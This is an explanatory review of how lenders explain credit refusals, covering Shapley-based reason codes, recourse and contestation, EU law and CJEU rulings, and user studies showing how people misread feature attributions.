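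This argument is convincing against using the perfect profile as the reference, but less so against using the average of all applicants, which the commentary also allows. Comparing the applicant with people who just passed also has a drawback, because any weakness she shares with them disappears from her reasons. She is 25 points below the maximum for card use, more than for any other factor, but only 2 points below those who just passed. If paying down her cards is the easiest way for her to gain 10 points, she will not learn that from the notice.

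Someone must also choose which point near the line to use as the reference. One candidate is the approved point closest to the applicant, which would show her the smallest change that leads to approval. Nair and colleagues see two difficulties with this choice. The line is an estimate from data, and a reference point that differs for every applicant is hard to explain to customers who compare their notices. They also suggest looking for the closest point using only features that people can readily change.

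### Comparing applicants with real people who passed

A calculated reference may not match any real applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, from October 2026, avoids this by using actual applicants who were narrowly approved. The researchers tested the idea on simulated credit records, with a model that refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people from a narrow band just inside the approval cutoff, calculating Shapley values against each of the 50 and averaging the results.

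They chose the 50 people either at random from the band or by similarity to the applicant, measured by how often the model's decision trees sorted the two into the same final group. Switching from the random people to the similar ones changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which the researchers knew because they had written it, changed the leading reason for only about 7 percent. The choice between two sensible comparison groups therefore mattered more than the model's errors, even though everyone in both groups had only just passed.

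The clearest case is an applicant who had one seriously overdue account and was using 53 percent of a card limit of about $31,000. The total gap in log odds between this applicant and each group was almost the same.

| Factor | Against random people who just passed | Against similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Past-due accounts | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Card balance, limit and use | −0.07 | 1.14 |
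| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The applicant used 53 percent of her card limits, the same as the random group's average, so card use explained none of the gap. Her past-due account stood out because only about half of that group had one. Everyone in the similar group had a past-due account, but they used only 27 percent of their limits on average, so card use became the leading reason. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large.

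The third row shows how a short notice can mislead. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, and the simulated formula treats a long history as a slight disadvantage for people with high card use. If she were compared with the random group, a notice with two reasons would name past-due accounts and length of credit history. Since the lender need not explain how a factor counted, she would surely conclude that her history was too short. The researchers built this pattern into the formula to test their methods, and they caution that it is not evidence about real borrowers. But a lender whose model had learned such a pattern could send the same misleading notice and still comply with the commentary.

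The similar group suits an applicant who wants to know what separates her from people with records like hers. It can point her to something she can change, such as how much of her limit she uses, rather than an overdue account she can't undo. But this comparison can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender's model penalises people from district A, and the lender compares each refused applicant from A with approved applicants from A. District then receives a share of zero and never appears in a notice. The lender must not leave out a principal reason, but whether district counts as one depends on the lender's choice of comparison group. To check that the choice isn't hiding discrimination, an auditor would need to see how the lender selects the group and, ideally, recalculate the reasons against people from other districts.

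*Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) extends the use of real comparisons by explaining a refusal through an existing accepted case and listing exactly how the scores differ. It acknowledges that a program free to invent a profile can find a smaller change that leads to approval than any real applicant shows.

### The largest share or the most useful correction

After choosing a reference, the lender must still decide what makes a reason "principal". The Wells Fargo procedure names the factors with the largest shares of the gap. A lender could instead name the factors whose correction would improve the score most. On a scorecard that only adds points, the two rules always produce the same list. They can produce different lists when factors interact. If two factors together cause a penalty, the Wells Fargo procedure splits it between their shares, even though correcting either factor would remove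 all of it.

Shapley shares have the advantage of counting a joint penalty only once. They also credit both factors when either one is enough to trigger a penalty, whereas ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would name neither. But Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the commentary that defines principal reasons as the largest shares. A notice also lists factors without numbers, so the applicant never sees the exact sum, which is the main advantage of Shapley values.

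Corrections serve the aim of informing applicants better than shares do. An applicant who can change only one thing wants to know which change would help most. An applicant whose record contains an error needs the notice to lead her to it, and shares may not do that if the error is part of a joint penalty. Colorado's requirement to show customers the data would reduce this problem, because an applicant could find the wrong figure even if the notice named other factors. Elsewhere in the United States, she may have to request her credit report and check it without knowing where to look.

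The aim of preventing discrimination doesn't favour either shares or single corrections, because each can hide a forbidden ground. If a model penalises a neighbourhood only in combination with a short credit history, shares halve the neighbourhood's weight and may push it off the list of reasons. If living there is enough for the penalty, but the applicant also meets another condition that is enough by itself, single corrections hide the neighbourhood completely. A lender or auditor looking for a forbidden ground should therefore calculate both.

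The conflict is smaller in practice than these examples suggest, for two reasons. A notice can name up to four factors and still follow the commentary's advice, and a longer list is more likely to include the factors that either rule would put first. Grouping features also keeps some joint penalties from being split between factors. In the Wells Fargo demonstration, the researchers found noticeable interactions in two pairs of features, and each pair fell within a single group. But some interaction between groups remained. When the researchers grouped the other features, the second applicant's share for length of credit history rose from 26 to 30 percent, which could not have happened if length of credit history had acted independently of them.

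Ranking factors by how many points correcting each one would add also requires a reference, because the lender has to decide what value to correct each factor to. On the scorecard, raising the payment record to the level of applicants who barely passed adds 4 points, while raising it to the maximum adds 20.

Anyone who tests software for writing notices must also decide what counts as a good reason. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, tested such software with the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). Shanklin and colleagues note that the study assessed the disclosed reasons by different criteria from those implicit in the Wells Fargo ranking.

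The lender has discretion over which reasons appear, because several choices of groups, comparison applicants and ranking rules are defensible. If the lender records its choices before it scores anyone, an examiner can rerun the calculation with different ones and see whose reasons change.

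## Can a refused applicant use the reasons to change or challenge the decision?

A list of reasons can help a refused applicant, but it is rarely enough for her to change or challenge the decision. She also needs to know how large a change would be enough and what else would change with it, or, if she wants to challenge the decision, to have evidence that the lender got her case wrong.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls recourse forward-looking because it aims at a future decision, and contestation backward-looking because it aims to revoke a past one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) says the two also start from opposite assumptions. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would probably not have repaid the loan and wants to change that along with the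 decision, whereas one who contests the refusal believes she would have repaid.

### Why a reason is not yet advice

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan warn that a list of important features doesn't translate directly into actions an applicant can take. Some features are out of the applicant's control. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) gives the example of an applicant whom the model would have approved if he were 50 or younger.

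A reason also usually doesn't specify how much a feature would have to change for the applicant to be approved. An applicant refused because of "income" can't tell whether she needs another 1,000 a year or another 50,000, and US lenders don't even have to state in the notice whether a feature was too high or too low.

Changing one feature can also change others. Górski mentions cancelling credit cards as an action that might reverse a refusal. Suppose an applicant has two cards, each with a $5,000 limit, and owes $3,000 on one and nothing on the other. Cancelling the unused card would raise her use of her total limit from 30 to 60 percent, and a model that penalises high card use may then raise her risk score.

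### A raise that also changes savings

Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues use a small example to show how much such side effects matter. A lender approves anyone for whom

income + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

The applicant earns 75,000 a year and has savings of 25,000. Her total is 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, so the lender refuses her. If her savings stay the same, she needs an income of 100,000 to be approved. A program that looks for a counterfactual explanation by changing only her income would report that figure.

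But people who earn more can usually save more. In the example, each extra unit of income adds 0.3 to savings. A raise of r then adds r to the total directly and another 5 × 0.3r = 1.5r through savings:

200,000 + 2.5r = 225,000, so r = 10,000

An income of 85,000 is therefore enough, because her savings rise to 28,000. The raise specified in the counterfactual explanation was two and a half times what she needed.

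The error can also go the other way. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city and she has to draw on her savings to live there.

| Change in savings per extra unit of income | Income needed | Savings at that income |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 85,000 | 28,000 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| −0.1 | 125,000 | 20,000 |
| −0.2 | No income is enough | – |

In the third row, an applicant who followed the advice and reached an income of 100,000 would have savings of 22,500 and a total of 212,500, so the lender would refuse her again.

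Feature attributions would help her even less. If the reference is an approved applicant with an income of 100,000 and savings of 30,000, the Shapley values assign half of the gap to income and half to savings. Yet she could be approved by making a single deposit of 5,000, while raising only her income would require at least 10,000 more every year.

Someone has to estimate the 0.3, and an average over past customers could mislead. Customers with higher incomes may have larger savings because they are older, in which case a raise would add less to savings than estimated.

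### Getting the loan and being able to repay it

The applicant could also borrow 5,000 from her brother the day before she applies and put it in her savings account. Her total would reach 225,000 and the lender would approve her, but she would owe 5,000 more and be no more likely to repay. The unused second credit card that lowers card use works the same way. Freiesleben and colleagues would not count either as successful recourse, because on their definition the applicant must both get the loan and repay it.

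A raise is different, because it leaves her with more money for the instalments. This matters to her too, because a default would leave her with debts and a worse credit record. Borrowing money to show higher savings may also stop working. If many applicants do this, high savings will predict repayment less well, and the lender may retrain the model or raise the threshold. Even honest advice about how to get approved holds only as long as the lender keeps the same rule.

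### What an explanation can reveal about a mistake

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal might object that the explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case, not necessarily in her case.

A refusal can be wrong in two ways, both judged by the lender's own aims. The applicant may be someone who would have repaid, although nobody can observe this in advance. Or the model may put her probability of repayment below the lender's threshold when the true probability, given the features the lender uses, is above it.

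Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of 40,000, and a counterfactual explanation shows that the lender would have approved her at 40,100. She objects that such similar applicants should get the same decision. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the wrong one may be the approval at 40,100 rather than her refusal.

LIME's explanations can contradict the expectation that asking for a larger loan should not improve an applicant's chances. In the invented case below, the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability of repayment is above 70 percent.

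| Loan requested | True probability of repayment | Model's estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60% | 60% | Refused |
| 11,000 | 58% | 65% | Refused |

An applicant who asked for 10,000 would learn from LIME that a larger loan raises her estimate. The model is wrong about the larger loan, but its estimate for the loan she requested is exact, and both refusals are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues add that even this modest conclusion holds only if LIME's linear formula fits the model closely. Otherwise, the error may be in the formula rather than the model.

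They prove a similar result for Anchors, a method that finds rules such as "the model refuses nearly all similar applicants with two late payments". Such a rule may conflict with an applicant's view that her high salary should be enough by itself. If she is right, and enough similar applicants have both a high salary and two late payments, the lender has decided some similar case wrongly, but perhaps not hers.

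Shapley values do no better. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that even when they are computed with counterfactual cases as the reference, they rely heavily on the model's outputs for cases very different from the applicant's. The values therefore cannot reliably reveal errors in cases like hers, as the impossibility theorems would lead one to expect.

These proofs show that a clash can occur when a refusal is correct, but not how often this happens. If clashes turned out to be much more common among wrongly refused applicants, a clash would be a good reason for a lender to review the case, though still not to reverse the refusal.

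An applicant may also object that the lender should not use her age or her neighbourhood at all. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside because research on fairness already covers them. Attributions can support this kind of objection, since a non-zero marginal Shapley value shows that the model uses the feature.

### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that applicants look for other evidence: wrong data, relevant facts that the model leaves out, and disagreement among equally good models.

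Developers make many choices that the data cannot settle, down to the random seed that starts the training. Different choices would have produced other models that predict about as well, and some of those might approve the applicant. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, of which 30 approve her and 70 refuse. Given her true probability of repayment, only one answer is correct. If it is approval, 70 models are wrong, and if it is refusal, 30 are wrong. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her:

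chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

She could fairly ask for a second look on this basis. But the 30 percent describes the lender's way of building models, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, the lender happened to use one of the 70 models that got it right. The formula also gives zero when all 100 models refuse her, even if they share an error. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to draw the comparison models at random and without regard to the applicant's data, so that a lender cannot select models that agree with its decision.

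The case is simpler when the data are wrong. In the constructed loan model, correcting a mistaken record of high card use would reverse the applicant's refusal, but correcting a mistaken record of a missed payment would not. The lender can hardly dispute these results without doubting the model it used to refuse her.

To make such a case, the applicant has to see her data and find out what the model would decide if the values were correct. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which lets an applicant try a limited set of inputs, and Huang and Grote likewise suggest a limited number of queries. People could also use these queries to learn how to obtain loans they can't repay, so lenders have a reason to allow only a few. Lenders may also worry about revealing how their models work.

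Sometimes the data are correct but incomplete. Suppose an applicant has a high card balance because of work travel, and a letter from her employer promising to repay it. The model has no feature for such a letter. Freiesleben and colleagues compare such an applicant to a student accused of cheating who shows the professor her earlier drafts. They prove that using the extra evidence would never increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender had the best possible model both with and without it.

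That result is about averages over people for whom the evidence is available. In practice, applicants submit only the facts that help them. The lender also has no model that includes the letter, so a person has to judge how much it improves the applicant's chance of repaying. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation and note that the applicant then has to explain herself to the lender.

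### Whether attributions help people find wrong data

A defender of attributions can reply that people check what a lender points out to them. The support for this view in *The explanation dialogues* comes from remarks by legal experts who judged sample explanations. One thought a counterfactual explanation allowed a customer "to verify that their data are entered correctly". Another thought SHAP scores would show customers where to inquire further. But the researchers had printed the customer's recorded data next to each of these explanations, so anyone could have checked the data without the scores.

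Huang and Grote call counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to detect data errors. Attributions can even draw attention away from such errors. Suppose an applicant earns 60,000, but the lender has recorded 40,000, and the reference income is also 40,000. Because the recorded and reference incomes match, income would not appear among her reasons, although correcting it might get her the loan.

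A full list of the applicant's data would expose the error. If the list has hundreds of entries, attributions can help her choose which to check first, and rerunning the model can then show whether a correction changes the result.

### What the Court of Justice has decided

In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if, for example, a contract requires it or the applicant consents. The applicant can then state her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

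Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies. In case C-634/21, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned scores from the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. The ruling allows an applicant to seek an explanation from the agency, which knows how it calculated the score even if the lender does not.

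In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good.

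An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule. The CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", but held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. If the real assessment differed from the result the company gave her, it must explain the difference.

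The Court added that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation does this more directly than a list of shares. But such a statement describes how the data influence the output, not what would happen if the applicant acted. In the savings example, the lender could truthfully write that an income of 100,000 would have led to approval, without telling the applicant that a raise to 85,000 would be enough.

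A company can't avoid the duty by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal such a secret. It also confirmed that a separate part of Article 15 lets a person check whether her data are correct.

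The judgment casts doubt on some earlier national decisions. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to factors across all cases. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's view that the right covers the result in the person's own case.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports their proposals. They connect the right to state one's view with submitting new evidence, and the right to an explanation with what-if access and information about disagreement among models. The judgment supports some of this, since the Court mentioned checking the data and showing the effect of different data, but it did not mention training other models for comparison. For that, Freiesleben and colleagues rely on a recital, part of the regulation's introductory text, which calls for companies to minimise errors.

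### The new credit directive and the AI Act

The new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers lending decisions that the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions may not cover. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. She can also state her view and request a review. Because this is a directive, she exercises these rights under the national law that implements it.

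Under Article 18(3), the lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and that information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. She could cite this rule to object to a factor drawn from her social contacts, for example, even if it predicts default well.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

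Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Article 86 may matter more to a job applicant whom a manager rejects after reading a system's recommendation, because the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not cover that rejection.

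The start date of Article 86 is also not entirely clear. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

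Article 86 is in a later chapter, so its August date appears unchanged. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Anyone who invokes it before December 2027 may face the objection that no system yet counts as high-risk.

The European consumer organisation BEUC has asked for official guidelines on Article 86. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes that companies explain significant decisions without being asked, with enough information for the consumer to recognise a breach of the law and complain to a regulator. These proposals go beyond the article's wording. The article gives a person a right to obtain explanations but does not list what they must contain.

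### How legal scholars judged sample explanations

*The explanation dialogues* examines whether legal experts think common explanation methods meet the GDPR's requirements. About thirty specialists were contacted, which led to nine usable questionnaires and six interviews. The participants took the role of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations of refusals by a model trained on German credit data.

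The explanations came from three methods. SHAP produced one plot of feature scores for the whole model and others for the individual customer. DiCE generated several counterfactual cases, and LORE gave one rule that led to the refusal and another that would lead to approval.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
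| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, this customer | 8 | Evenly split | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | No or unsure | Mixed |

One expert suspected that the plot for the whole model was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that a customer could improve her chances by moving money from her savings account to her current account. That interpretation mistakes a feature's score for the effect of changing the feature. Another expert thought that the DiCE explanation would please customers because it showed them how to become more creditworthy, but that it did not help anyone assess the risk of discrimination, which is an important ground for contesting a decision.

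The experts gave similar answers whether or not the bank had refused the customer correctly. Many found the explanations hard to understand, and some asked for plain text instead of plots. Four to nine people judged each explanation, so a single vote could change a verdict, and the researchers do not claim that the results hold generally. No customers took part, so the experts had to imagine what customers could do with the explanations.

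### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

Górski thinks better plots would not solve the problem, and bases this on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. The parties to a trial expect the judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired. The judge cannot replace that argument with a remark that an expert witness agreed.

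By the same reasoning, a bank that uses a credit score should tell the applicant which facts it relied on and why the law and the contract allow it to refuse her on those grounds. Górski calls technical explanations without such a justification a "regulatory fiction", because they formally satisfy a rule but give the consumer nothing to act on.

This proposal works well for challenging decisions because a justification, unlike a Shapley value of 0.15, contains claims that an applicant can dispute. If the lender writes that her address is relevant to her financial circumstances, she can answer that it isn't, and the lender has to defend the claim.

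A lender could write a persuasive justification unrelated to how its model reached the score. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, with logical rules as a safeguard against invented facts. Without an effective safeguard, such a system would make convincing but false justifications easy to produce. The CJEU requires a company to explain what it "actually applied", so a lender cannot offer a justification in place of an accurate account. Górski relies on legal argument and on studies of how people struggle with technical explanations, and does not test whether applicants make better use of justifications.

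In CK's case, the Vienna court's expert listed her date of birth, address and sex among the data that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. She might have learned from an accurate explanation that her address had lowered her score. To justify the refusal, the company would also have had to show why her address was relevant to whether she could pay €10 a month.

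## What do people infer when they are told which features mattered?

People often infer more than a feature-attribution explanation supports. Some assume that the scores show which way to change a feature. Others revise their beliefs about the outcome itself, as many business researchers did with SHAP and LIME. People can make these mistakes even when they read every score correctly, because ordinary habits of conversation can lead them to draw a false conclusion about causes from a correct list of features.

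### How a correct list can mislead

In a 2019 review of research from philosophy and psychology, the computer scientist Tim Miller concluded that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that they expect only one or two causes in answer, often something unusual or something a person could have done differently. An investigator explaining why a house burned down, for example, mentions the dropped cigarette but not the oxygen in the air.

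The philosopher Paul Grice explained that listeners work out what a speaker means from what the speaker says by assuming that the speaker is cooperative, and therefore truthful, relevant and as informative as necessary. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open, although the passer-by hasn't said so. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature.

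Suppose the lender with the constructed loan model tells the refused applicant that the main reason was her missed payment. As a report of the Shapley values this is correct, since 12 is the highest of the three. She might reason as follows:

1. She asked why the lender refused her rather than approved her.
2. The lender mentioned the missed payment, so that must be what separated her from approval.
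3. The lender would have put anything more important first.
4. If she had paid on time, she would therefore have the loan.

Every step would be reasonable in a conversation, but the conclusion is false. Without the missed payment she would score 30, which is still above the threshold of 25, so the lender would still refuse her. She wanted to know what kept her above the threshold, but the software divided up the whole difference between her score and that of an applicant with none of her problems. A missed payment also looks like the kind of cause people expect, because it is unusual and she could perhaps have avoided it.

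Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding to what they said. The passer-by could mention that the garage closes on Sundays. The lender could write, "Your missed payment raised your risk score, but we would have refused you anyway."

### Would an office plant raise Tom's salary?

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether explanations of a prediction change what people believe about the world. In their first experiment, 93 people in the UK and Ireland advised a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The 30 people in the control group read nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The other 32 also read a counterfactual explanation for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had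 owned an office plant.

Some of the factors were plausible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree. Others were irrelevant, like the plant, or more likely to be effects of a high salary, like renting a penthouse. Participants first rated each factor from 0 to 100 on how far they expected people with it to earn more, which is a question about association. They then rated how strongly they would recommend it to Tom in the hope of raising his salary, which depends on what would happen if he acted.

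People who saw the counterfactual explanations gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups, but their expectations did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. The explanations thus made the factors look more like causes without making them look like better predictors. The overall effect was small, and it was not significant for the degree or the choice between public and private employment, both of which people already thought worth recommending.

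The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first but gave half the groups a warning. The version for people who saw explanations stated that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause one, and that the explanations describe only these correlations. The warning lowered this group's recommendations enough that they no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

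If a lender put the warning in small print, it would probably not have the same effect, because participants saw it on its own page and the researchers reminded them of it before they answered the questions. The warning also addresses only one of the applicant's possible mistakes. She could learn from it that missed payments may not cause default and still not know whether paying on time would have got her the loan.

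Tešić and Hahn tested counterfactual explanations, not feature attributions. Telling people what would have happened if Tom had owned a plant suggests buying one more directly than showing them a bar labelled "office plant" does, so attributions may have a weaker effect. The researchers also made up the explanations rather than taking them from a real model, so the wording alone was enough to change people's advice.

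### A negative score taken as an instruction

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The interviewees saw SHAP attribution scores for Alex, who had applied for a higher card limit and received a low approval score from a model. They could generally tell which features had mattered most and whether each had helped or hurt.

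The interviewees had more trouble when the researchers asked what would happen if a feature's value increased. Four of the nine took the sign and size of the feature's SHAP score as the answer. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". Three interviewees used the signs to decide what Alex should change.

Following this rule is a mistake whenever a high value counts against the applicant. If using 80 percent of a card's limit lowers an applicant's approval score, following the rule would mean using even more of the limit. The correct answer to the researchers' question was that the scores don't contain enough information to tell.

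Showing people more explanations did not reliably help. The interviewees next saw the SHAP scores beside a counterfactual explanation and a set of response curves, which plot the model's output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Many kept using the display they found most intuitive and treated the others as confirmation. All nine wrongly used the curves to rank the features by importance. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation often failed to correct the original mistake, because it never told people what was wrong with their first inference.

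Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question and then shows one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, each of whom saw either SHAP scores or response curves. One group got only a short note about what the explanation communicates, a second used a version of the chatbot that only stated the limit, and a third used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

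| Correct responses | Note only | Chatbot states the limit | Chatbot also answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| SHAP scores, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Response curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

For SHAP scores, the chatbots improved results on both kinds of question, so people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. But the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study and had to ask at least ten questions during practice, which may explain part of the gain. The test also came straight afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

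The 28.7 percent figure measures how often people recognised the limits of the explanation. Some of the answers that the explanation didn't support may still have been true. A participant who knew from experience that paying on time helps a credit score, and answered accordingly, was not counted as correct even if the model worked that way.

A lender might be reluctant to state only the limits of an explanation. People who used the chatbot that did only this gave the SHAP explanation lower ratings for sufficient detail than people who got the short note. The full chatbot removed this disadvantage and also addressed the most common question that SHAP scores could not answer, which was what the applicant should change.

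### Beliefs that outlast the explanation

Attributions can also change how people judge later cases. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments. In the first, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest money with strangers. Participants doubled their stake if the stranger had chosen to repay and lost it otherwise. They saw ten traits of each stranger, such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI system's help, then repeated the first ten without help. Some saw only the system's predictions, while others also saw LIME scores.

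Predictions alone did not significantly change how participants weighed the traits afterwards. LIME scores increased the weight they gave to the two traits that LIME had shown to matter most, competitiveness by 149 percent and patience by 59 percent. Participants already believed that competitive people were less likely to repay and patient people more likely. At the start they relied most on agreeableness, which had almost no influence on the predictions. They relied on it less while they could see the LIME scores, but went back to it once the scores were gone.

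The explanations made people's decisions worse. With the system's help, participants who saw LIME scores made the more profitable choice 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent for those who saw only predictions. Most of the difference came from decisions about highly competitive strangers whom the system expected to repay. Participants who saw LIME scores overruled those predictions 46.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for the others. The predictions already accounted for competitiveness, but participants who saw its large negative score in effect counted it again.

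In the second experiment, 153 property professionals estimated the price per square metre of German flats that differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Before and after the task, the professionals stated how many euros each feature added to or took off the price. These figures changed by an average of €299 for those who saw SHAP scores, €165 for those who saw only predictions, and €166 for those who had no help. SHAP scores had about 50 percent more influence when they matched the direction of the effect the person already believed in.

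Those changed beliefs about the housing market were not necessarily causal. A large share of Green voters may just be a sign of a sought-after district. A professional who learns to expect higher prices where many people vote Green has learned something useful, and would be wrong only to expect prices to rise because residents switched parties. The experiment can't distinguish between these two beliefs.

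Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, ran a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union. A model rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high, and a counsellor could keep or change the rating. The 77 counsellors at three job centres saw the rating and the underlying risk score, while the 79 at three other centres also saw six features chosen by SHAP.

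The model tended to associate a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors tended to lower the rating for graduates. Among 5,728 people whom the model had rated as high risk, showing SHAP reduced the accuracy of the counsellors' final ratings by about 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six features. When it was, the reduction was about 10 points larger. Most of this extra loss occurred when counsellors changed the model's rating. Wan and colleagues suggest that the display drew attention to the disagreement and away from other relevant features.

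Reading the explanation causally could lead to this mistake. A counsellor may reasonably doubt that going to college causes unemployment and therefore treat the model's use of that feature as an error. But graduates who register at a job centre may differ from other graduates, so a college education could help predict who stays unemployed without being a cause. In that case, the counsellor would be wrong to overrule the model.

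The experiment doesn't establish that counsellors thought this way, because the researchers inferred their beliefs from how the group without SHAP changed the ratings. They also assigned whole job centres to each condition, and with only six centres, some of the difference could come from the centres themselves.

### Random scores and the feeling of understanding

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) compared real scores with a placebo to find out how much people gain from the content of an explanation. In each of ten rounds, 796 participants looked at explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and picked the model they thought would be more accurate. One group saw SHAP scores, another saw random numbers in the same style of bar chart, and two more saw the weights of simple linear models.

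Participants picked the better model 61.6 percent of the time with SHAP scores and 54.8 percent with random ones. Guessing would give 50 percent. In the version with extra features that were often empty, participants given random scores still chose correctly 60.2 percent of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants chose the model with the smaller error on the flat they were shown, which was the right choice in six of the ten rounds. Without a placebo group, researchers could have credited the explanation with that success. The experiment tested how people choose between models, so it does not show what they believed about causes.

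People can also feel that they understand a model when they don't. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik let 16 people explore a loan model for 10 to 15 minutes through SHAP scores with short plain-language explanations, then asked them to predict the model's output for six loan requests. Eleven said they understood at least which features mattered more than others, but only six of those eleven predicted the outputs better than chance. The group is too small to estimate how common this is, but the result is a reason not to judge explanations by asking people whether they understood.

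### When a language model writes the story

A lender can have a language model turn SHAP scores into a few paragraphs of prose instead of showing people bars and numbers. *Explingo* (2024) concluded that strong language models could write high-quality narratives from SHAP explanations. Readers often prefer such stories. But a good story connects events by cause and effect, and the only such connections in SHAP scores are between the model's own inputs and its output.

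A language model that turns feature scores into a story may have to supply the reasons the features mattered. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) prompted language models to suggest briefly why each feature could have contributed as it did. In one of their examples, a model predicts whether a football team will win an award, and the story says that fouls lowered the team's chances because people don't appreciate aggressive play. SHAP can show that fouls lowered the prediction, but the remark about aggressive play comes from the language model's general knowledge, and the scores can't confirm it.

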